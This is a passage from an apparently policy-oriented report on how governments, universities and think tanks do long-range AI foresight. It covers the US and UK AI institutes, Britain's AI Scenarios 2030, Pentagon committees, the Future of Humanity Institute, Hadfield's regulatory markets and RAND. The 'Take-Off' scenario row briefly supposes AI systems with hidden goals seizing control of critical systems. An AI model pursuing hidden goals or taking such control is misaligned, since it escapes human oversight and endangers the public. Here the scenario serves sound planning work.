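| Money | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | The smaller of the two national bodies | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not working on safety |
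| Forward-looking output | Trends report, planning for incidents with AI agents | Assessments of current models, unpublished since mid-2026 | Developers' own estimates of when they will reach new risk levels |

The US has most of the leading AI companies but spends far less than Britain on testing their models, though the size of the gap depends on what is counted. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer also counts $5 million for 2026, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the total to $15 million, or about one-sixth of the British figure.

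### What the 2025 name changes meant

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. When the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

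Critics saw both changes as a loss of mission. Discrimination by AI systems harms people now, and an institute that stops studying it will give ministers a narrower view of future risks. In the American case, Lutnick's language also suggested that staff should avoid findings that might justify new rules.

The other reading is that both institutes dropped subjects where they had little special advantage and continued the technical work that only governments can do well, such as testing whether a model helps design a weapon. Britain's record since then mostly supports this reading. The American centre also kept testing, and in autumn 2025 published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

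The more serious damage to the US centre came in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department took details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website in May, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments in June. The next director resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

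Some people told ABC News that this closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Some work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI released in October to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. But outsiders can't learn from a partner's test how the newest models performed in the government's own evaluations. A commissioner can learn more about an institute from whether it still publishes unwelcome results than from its name.

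### Britain's five AI scenarios

Foresight units examine what might happen if present trends continue, speed up or break down. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) is one of the most detailed public examples. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the department for science, and intends it as a common starting point for planning across government.

The office first used the method in 2023, when it developed an initial set of scenarios with more than 70 experts. They began with five "critical uncertainties", important questions that nobody could yet answer, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. For each one they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13.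 Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative.

For the 2026 edition, the office made AI's effect on jobs a separate uncertainty from the use of AI, bringing the total to six, and scored each from one to five. It also rewrote all the evidence and stories.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit what AI may do, few jobs disappear, and security measures contain most harms |
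| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so benefits spread widely but attackers get ahead of defenders |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, allies agree safety standards, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
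| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, safety loses priority, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

Policy teams are supposed to test their plans against each scenario. For example, the proposal for compulsory insurance against losses caused by AI agents could work in Augmented Growth, where identifiable companies sell agents under shared standards. In Open Frontier, many people would run downloaded models that no insurer has checked. In Take-Off, so many large losses could occur at once that insurers go bankrupt. A team that finds these weaknesses now can add a rule for downloaded models or a public fund for extreme losses.

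The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, because a plan already built into a scenario could not be tested against it. They also include no probabilities. It is sensible not to put a precise number on a detailed story, but this leaves a department with no guidance on how much to spend on each danger. The office lists other limits, including its assumption that more capable AI will usually be used more. Laws, costs or public distrust could prevent that.

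The scenarios cover a short period for planning new institutions. A department that read them in June 2026 and needed five years to pass a law and set up an agency would finish in 2031, after the main stories end. Each scenario has a brief outlook to 2040, but the office warns that outcomes become much more uncertain by then. The scenarios are therefore better for testing existing plans than for deciding which institutions a country will need in the late 2030s.

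Two of the more cautious scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, describe AI in 2030 as still limited at producing novel insights, but AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems three months after publication. In both scenarios, AI outperforms experts in fields where answers can be verified, such as software. Mathematics is also such a field, so the proof doesn't rule them out, but a team using them should revise the scenarios' assumptions about scientific research. The first edition didn't reach the public until April 2025, and a similar delay now would make a set of scenarios out of date by the time it was published.

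### Defence and intelligence foresight

Defence and intelligence agencies have a longer history of planning decades ahead than most other parts of government, because an aircraft or submarine may stay in service for 40 years. They can also use intelligence about rival countries' AI programmes that civilian analysts never see. But most of their work is classified, so outsiders can seldom judge its quality or learn from its mistakes.

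The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the long-term military strengths of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015, under presidents of both parties. In the early 1990s his staff argued that precision weapons and sensor networks would change war as much as tanks and aircraft carriers had between the world wars. This long-range analysis was useful because it showed military planners how war was likely to change without having to predict exactly when. Critics, including Senator Grassley, later complained that the office spent too much on outside studies of doubtful value and kept poor records of what it received.

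Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March 2025, reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities. A new office could do similar work, but staff who spent years learning to compare military powers may not come back. An office built around current priorities is also less likely to question them.

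The US intelligence community had a long-range unit, the Strategic Futures Group. It was part of the National Intelligence Council, which from 1997 published an unclassified report called *Global Trends* about every four years. The 2008 edition described how a new, highly contagious respiratory illness could cause a pandemic before 2025. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the group. Her office said that the draft of the next report broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. It did not release the draft, so outsiders could not tell whether the analysts had been biased or the administration had simply disliked their work.

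National security planning can be partly public. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Officials can let outsiders challenge the scenarios that shape their plans and discuss classified evidence separately.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

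In December 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon an unusually clear order to prepare for future AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or reach AGI.

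The law requires the committee to forecast how AI models, computer chips and related technologies could develop over different periods, and what rivals might do with them. The committee must also examine how advanced AI would affect military commanders and whether people could still override it. Finally, it has to set measurable goals and identify the money, staff and equipment the department would need.

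The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and budgets. The committee must meet at least every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon may put secret material in an annex but must publish the rest. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

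Few bodies have as strong a written mandate to look ahead as this committee. Its members can also change budgets and orders, so their analysis could lead directly to decisions. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress provided no dedicated staff or money. The committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have demanding jobs and may pass the work to junior officials, who would be tempted to meet the legal requirement and put off the difficult disagreements.

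It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee had been established or had met, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans, and regular questions like this may do more than the deadline to keep the committee active. The January report will be the first product the law requires the Pentagon to publish.

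A new Congress takes office on 3 January, four weeks before that report is due, so some members who receive it may know little about why their predecessors asked for it. A useful report would contain dated forecasts, name an official responsible for each recommendation and say which events would change the plan. A report that only lists opportunities and principles would suggest that the committee treated its task as a formality.

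An audit of a related office, which runs the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme to make military AI safe and trustworthy, gives some reason to worry. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during the gap that they could have solved better together.

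GAO's audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 378 uses of AI across the department and 64 lines of work in its plan for responsible AI. It recommended that officials define the council's duties and fix the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. The staffing figure was eight months old when the audit appeared in October, and it describes a different body from the steering committee. But the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who oversees the programme, also sits on the steering committee. If that office cannot staff its present duties, it will struggle to also support a study of AGI.

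### The White House orders and the unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that they had still not published it. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had already described secret safety measures that officials were working out with companies, and an approach that lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc".

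On 29 September President Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The president and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies complied. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

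On 4 October the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the groups the task force plans to consult include consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The president has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

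The task force has access to the president and to classified material, which is more than most analysts get. However, Clayton heads the intelligence office that closed its own long-range group a year earlier, and it is unclear how far ahead the task force will look.

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A published weakness could help an attacker, a company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass, and developers may share less if their trade secrets leak. These reasons don't justify keeping the framework's rules secret too. A hospital or a state government could prepare for new models more easily if it knew which dangers federal testers look for and what happens when they find one.

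Outsiders also cannot tell a careful agency from an idle one when its work is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone and should have evidence they can verify. The same standard should apply to a government's assurance that it has tested a model. Anyone who commissions work from an agency should settle in the contract what the agency will publish, because publication is much harder to negotiate after an unwelcome finding.

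### Other constraints on agencies

Agencies work on what their ministers care about, and this can change within months. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham telling a parliamentary committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet. Four months into the job, he was extremely relieved that he had. British officials had been writing AI scenarios since 2023, so the analysis existed long before the prime minister felt he needed it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

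Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon put speed first, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not reliably do what its users intend. An analyst inside the department can question this judgement, but few senior officials will support a report that recommends delay.

Pay also limits whom agencies can hire and keep. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Public institutes can still attract people who want to serve the public or compare models from many companies, but those people often leave after a few years and take recent technical knowledge with them. Agencies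 can lose less of that knowledge by using short secondments and keeping good records, though secondments from industry risk capture by the companies involved.

Making rules takes much longer than building a model. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, largely in response to systems like ChatGPT, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the first draft. American agencies can try to save time by applying an old statute to a new technology, but they have had less freedom to do this since the end of *Chevron* deference.

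Another section of the defence act that created the steering committee shows the problem on a smaller scale. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Companies will have released many new models by then. The section also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so it may exclude a powerful model that only a few specialists use.

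Elections can end work that takes longer than one term. President Biden issued a broad order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, after agencies had spent more than a year carrying it out. The British institute has been more stable and has now served three prime ministers from two parties. One likely reason is that each of them could use its technical results for different policies, whereas the Biden order was itself a policy.

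### Protecting forward-looking work

A statute makes it harder for an administration to close an agency or take away its duties. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from June, would write a national AI centre into law. Transformer reports that the bill would also raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of the standards institute. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. But the Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law and has had no money since 1995, so a secure budget matters at least as much.

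If Congress moved the centre out of the Commerce Department, its staff would only face different conflicts of interest. Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which a warning about a popular American product may not help. Some lawmakers have considered the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, or the State Department, but each has its own priorities. A director with a fixed term, who could be dismissed only for misconduct, would give the staff more protection in any department.

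Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy and public finances, is a good model for an AI forecasting office. A 2011 law gives it a right to the government information it needs and complete discretion over how it does its work. It publishes forecasts that embarrass ministers, and it explains in regular evaluations where its past forecasts were wrong. An AI forecasting office could likewise have legal access to test results and incident reports, and a duty to score its old predictions every year. It would have to update its forecasts far more often than an economic forecaster does.

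Publication rules work best if legislators set them before anyone knows the findings. The steering committee's law does this by requiring a public report and allowing a secret annex. Basumallik and colleagues also favour the rule that officials must brief Congress within 30 days of each major step in the Pentagon's model assessments. Such briefings would show early if a committee had stopped meeting or could not hire staff. The law could also require the responsible minister to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, as British ministers have agreed to do for the Law Commission.

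Even a well-designed agency can lose its director, budget or permission to publish in a single week. A commissioner can prepare for this by having a university or another outside body keep a copy of the unclassified data, methods and forecasts. If the agency closes, others can continue its work.

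## Universities

A university can keep studying a subject long after ministers lose interest in it. Philip Tetlock moved between universities during his study of long-range forecasts, but still had the data when the last forecasts came due, 34 years after he began. Few government offices have kept one project going for so long. Academics can also pursue questions that no client has asked. But a commissioner has limited control over the subject and the deadline, and little assurance that anyone will turn the findings into advice.

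### Where the long horizon comes from

Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can normally end only for serious misconduct or a financial emergency. A tenured professor can spend years on an unfashionable question, publish a conclusion that embarrasses a funder, and correct it a decade later.

Academics also produce methods, which go out of date more slowly than facts about particular AI models. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg studied safety reports on particle accelerators, the subject of the German court case about black holes. They noticed that a report may put the chance of disaster far below the chance that the report itself contains a serious mistake. If *A* means that the report's argument is sound, the chance of a disaster *X* is:

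P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1 in a billion if the argument for that figure is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk. A government can apply the same check to an AI developer's claim that a catastrophe is almost impossible, regardless of the model.

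Tenure protects fewer academics than outsiders tend to assume. The American Association of University Professors found that 68% of US faculty held posts outside the tenure system in autumn 2021, up from about 47% in 1987. The professor who signs a research contract may have tenure, but the people who do most of the research leave when the funding ends.

### Grants, journals and review times

Research grants usually last a few years and require agreed outputs. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how this affected the Oxford institute where Sandberg worked, which later became well known for research on AI risk. At first it had three salaried researchers besides its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. From November 2005 to July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal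 papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, but Sandberg accepts that researchers may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants.

Academic promotion often depends on publishing in the leading journals of one discipline. A study of who should pay for losses caused by AI agents needs law, economics and computer science, but a young legal scholar may get little credit for a paper in a computing journal. In 2004 the social scientist Diana Rhoten published a study of six interdisciplinary research centres at universities. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, quotes her finding that most were "loosely connected individuals searching for intersections, not cohesive groups tackling well-defined problems". The centres had adequate funding and researchers who wanted to work together. Six centres are a small sample from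 long before today's AI, but the result suggests a commissioner can't get joint analysis just by funding a centre.

AI developers can also release several generations of models in the time it takes to publish an academic paper. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first posted the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) online in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. By the time a law journal published the full article, OpenAI had released GPT-5. Hadfield and Clark revised the work in between, so peer review does not explain the whole delay.

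Many researchers avoid the wait for peer review by posting papers on preprint servers. The main one for AI is arXiv. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that the October total still rose, to 42,152, a record at the time. AI has made plausible papers much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. A commissioner should therefore give little weight to how many papers a group has published and pay an independent expert to examine the ones that matter.

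### Computing power and access to models

Universities once built many of the largest AI models. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By then, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. According to a more recent Stanford University count, reported in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025.

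*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars, not counting the cost of adapting and running it. Academics can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but they can't reproduce the largest AI models and experiment on them. They can send test questions to a commercial chatbot, for example about self-harm, but this doesn't show them how often real users ask such questions, which filters shape the answers, or whether the company changes the model afterwards.

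Academics can still do useful experiments on small models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) found that a university team could train a copy of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four graphics chips in 18 days. The original developers had used 64 chips for three days. Small models can help explain how training affects behaviour, but some abilities appear only in larger ones. Research on liability law or treaties needs hardly any computing power.

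### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with three years of initial funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Its researchers looked for important subjects that other academics neglected, showed that it was possible to study them rigorously, and tried to attract others to the field. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), which few officials would have commissioned in 2009. It became a bestseller, influenced technology executives, and helped make AI risk a serious subject of research.

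Sandberg reports that Open Philanthropy then made larger grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. It employed researchers on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, which let it take chances on unusual people but gave them little job security.

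In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute, and much of the institute's £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

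In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that lost a chance to expand because the university found it too difficult to accept a grant for hiring outside software engineers.

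Ough also interviewed people who blamed the institute's management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Another former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg accepts that the institute did too little to build a stable relationship with the faculty.

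The institute's reputation suffered again in January 2023, when Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said it was closing the institute because the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and that the email had played no part. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

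The accounts are consistent if the institute and the faculty had different priorities. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Wallsten also argues that an interdisciplinary centre with outside money and a high public profile did not fit rules designed to manage faculty and degree programmes. He sees a similar weakness at Georgetown's CSET, a university think tank that also depends heavily on one philanthropic funder.

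Ough noted in November 2024 that the more conventional Global Priorities Institute had survived in the same faculty, but it closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its closing page gives no reason, so its closure does not show whether better relations with the faculty would have saved Bostrom's institute.

Funding did not protect the work at Oxford, where the AI governance researchers were able to continue as a group because they left the university. Before funding a university centre, a commissioner should find out who can freeze its hiring, how quickly it can employ people from outside academia, and whether a team may leave with its grant and data.

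### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI

In 2014 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and his wife Mary endowed a study of AI at Stanford intended to last a century. The university invests the endowment and spends the income, so the study does not have to win a new grant every few years. The study, called AI100, has a standing committee of experts from around the world, now led by the Toronto computer scientist Sheila McIlraith. Every five years, a new panel answers the same set of questions.

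The first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, about how AI might change a typical North American city, in 2016. The panel was too optimistic in expecting self-driving transport to become commonplace soon. It also found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. That was a reasonable judgement about the AI of 2016, but it gave governments little reason to prepare for the frontier models that arrived within a decade. The panel could hardly have foreseen the design of those models, because researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, in 2017.

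The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* summarises the report's conclusion that the field had reached a turning point and people needed to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse. The panel discussed large language models and warned about disinformation, and both soon became central to AI policy. It showed better foresight than the 2016 panel, though over a much shorter period. Both panels mostly avoided numerical probabilities, so nobody can score them as Tetlock scored his forecasters.

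Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, names the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge as chair of the 2026 panel. Since the previous panel reported, chatbots have reached the mass market and OpenAI's agents have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Five years is too long between updates on what AI can do, but it suits questions about how expert opinion and society have changed. The study also led to the annual AI Index, which collects data on AI research, the economy and policy. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is its ninth edition. A commissioner could likewise pay for annual data alongside a slower review.

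### Hadfield's case for new legal infrastructure

Hadfield's work illustrates what academics can contribute. She wrote about how societies produce law for years before ChatGPT, and her main ideas do not depend on any particular AI model. She now argues that debates about AI governance focus mostly on which rules developers should follow and neglect how transformative AI could disrupt the courts and agencies that make and enforce those rules. She rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology that existing legal methods can handle.

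She therefore wants governments to build "legal infrastructure", meaning the institutions and processes that produce and apply rules, including a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks, but they would not have to meet a safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that someone has the right to work. If one developer reported a serious danger, the government could halt most sales by suspending registrations.

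New York has begun to register large AI developers, but Hadfield's register would cover individual models and make buyers share responsibility for checking them. Hadfield's register would work less well for models that people download and run privately, because there may be no sale at which to check them.

Hadfield would also register AI agents. If an agent orders goods for a business and nobody pays, the supplier may not know whom to sue. Company law solved a similar problem with public registers that name someone who must accept legal papers, so a claimant does not have to trace the shareholders. A register of agents could name a responsible person or company. If legislators later decided that agents could own property and be sued directly, the same register could record each agent's assets. A government could therefore start the register before deciding whether agents should be legal persons.

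### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark think that current AI regulation has two weaknesses. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements and keep them current. Industry bodies know more, but nobody elected them to decide how much danger or discrimination the public should accept. Their proposed solution, a regulatory market, would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
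2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can penalise them.
5. The government audits the results and can revoke the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

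All the private regulators would have to reach the same outcome, so they would compete on cost and convenience. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better tools, such as software that automatically samples and audits a bank's AI decisions. A private regulator could also seek licences in several countries. Each government would keep its own goals, and a company could meet those goals without hiring a different regulator in every country.

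In the most detailed example, licensed firms would test whether frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. A government expert group would first judge whether a firm's methods justified "high confidence" that a model could not give such help, and might add precise measures later.

The proposal has a partial precedent in American finance, where a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. It has no competitors, however, so its record provides little evidence about competition between regulators, the most original part of the proposal. Clark's company would be subject to the system he helped to design, which is a good reason for independent review.

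The obvious objection to private AI regulators is that companies would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments whose sellers paid them. Hadfield and Clark discuss this failure, along with the American aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX crashes. They reply that the rating agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for errors. A private AI regulator that failed could lose its licence and all its business. Hadfield adds that companies also capture public officials, and thinks private regulators would probably be no easier to capture.

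That reply depends on a credible threat to revoke licences, which would be hard to maintain in frontier AI. If there are six developers and a private regulator needs three clients to cover its costs, the market can support only two regulators. Revoking one regulator's licence would leave the other with a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market for regulators. They suggest having regulators operate globally and limiting market shares, but neither measure would create more frontier developers.

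The outcome would also be difficult to measure. A government can count road accidents and identify a regulator whose clients have too many, but it can't wait for an attack to judge protection against biological weapons. The expert group would have to assess the testers' methods instead, so the government would still need many of the specialists it struggles to hire. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model reduces this need without removing it and can't supply the political will to regulate.

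Regulatory markets look most promising where many companies cause frequent, measurable harm, as with biased hiring software or fraudulent bank transactions. They are much less suited to rare catastrophes involving a few frontier developers. A government could try them on hiring software first, because mistakes there would be easier to find and correct.

### What to ask academics

Academics are best at questions whose answers will still be useful in three years. If a ministry wants to know who should pay for losses caused by AI agents, a law school could study how earlier industries responded to strict liability, compulsory insurance and registration. Economists could examine whether those rules changed what companies did or just drove small firms out of the market. The ministry should ask a government testing body how often the latest agents fail, because most universities can't find out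 and the answer will soon change.

A contract can correct some academic incentives by funding the core team for at least five years, requiring short working papers on fixed dates, and naming the official who must respond to them. It can also require researchers from different disciplines to agree on one set of conclusions. If the final report has separate chapters on law, economics and computing that never affect one another, the commissioner has probably paid for the kind of loose group Rhoten described.

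Wallsten warns that without a clear organising problem, talented people produce "smart work on questions that may not matter". A commissioner can check for this before the research begins by asking the team to list the likely answers and say what the ministry would do in response to each. If the ministry would do the same thing in every case, the team should study something else. Later warning signs include progress reports that count citations but mention no decisions, and conclusions that rest on tests of models nobody uses any more.

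Wallsten suggests revising or abandoning the design of his proposed institute if its research has not informed a single policy decision, regulation or company choice within five years. That test is fair for commissioned work on liability but may be too strict for exploratory research. The Future of Humanity Institute might have failed it in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* appeared. A better early test of exploratory research is whether researchers elsewhere have started to use its ideas.

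## Think tanks and independent research institutes

Think tanks, which are usually non-profits, study public policy and try to influence it. Their researchers don't have to teach or win elections, and they can publish without waiting for a journal. Lawyers, economists and engineers can work on one team without worrying about which university department will promote them. These freedoms help explain why small institutes produce so much of the long-range work on AI governance.

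On 5 November 2026, the independent institute METR published its study of Anthropic's progress. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, released new forecasts that relied on it. They warned that they had worked quickly and that their modelling might contain errors.

Institutes also write proposals before anyone in power asks for them. Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that policy often stays the same for years and then changes suddenly, as when the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. Legislators then need proposals that are already worked out. Watney is head of public policy at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a grant-maker that funds much of this work.

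### RAND and nuclear strategy

The main precedent is the RAND Corporation. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted scientists to keep working on military problems after the war. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* recounts that Project RAND, short for "research and development", began in December 1945 and became a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in March 1946. Its first report, two months later, was a design study for a satellite, 11 years before Sputnik. Douglas also sold aircraft to the military, which created a conflict of interest, and in 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* attributes RAND's early success to stable money, talented people, the best computers of the time and freedom from micromanagement.

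In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues instead asked how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, and found that the Soviet Union could destroy most of the bombers at the planned bases before they took off. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The team had to give about 90 briefings to persuade the Air Force.

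The study gave practical form to the idea of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An enemy who expects retaliation has little to gain by attacking. Wallsten counts this idea and crisis stability among the concepts that RAND and affiliated researchers developed over about fifteen years. Crisis stability means that neither side can improve its position by striking first, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war. Wallsten thinks the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on these concepts, but he accepts that nobody can know whether they would have emerged without RAND.

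RAND's work on Vietnam was much less successful. From 1964 its researchers interviewed Vietnamese prisoners and defectors for the Pentagon. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, told officials that bombing was breaking the enemy's morale. His colleague Konrad Kellen studied the same interviews and concluded that the enemy would not give up. Gouré's message suited officials who had already decided to escalate. Wallsten, drawing on Alex Abella's history of RAND, blames the broader mistake of assuming that people behave rationally and predictably.

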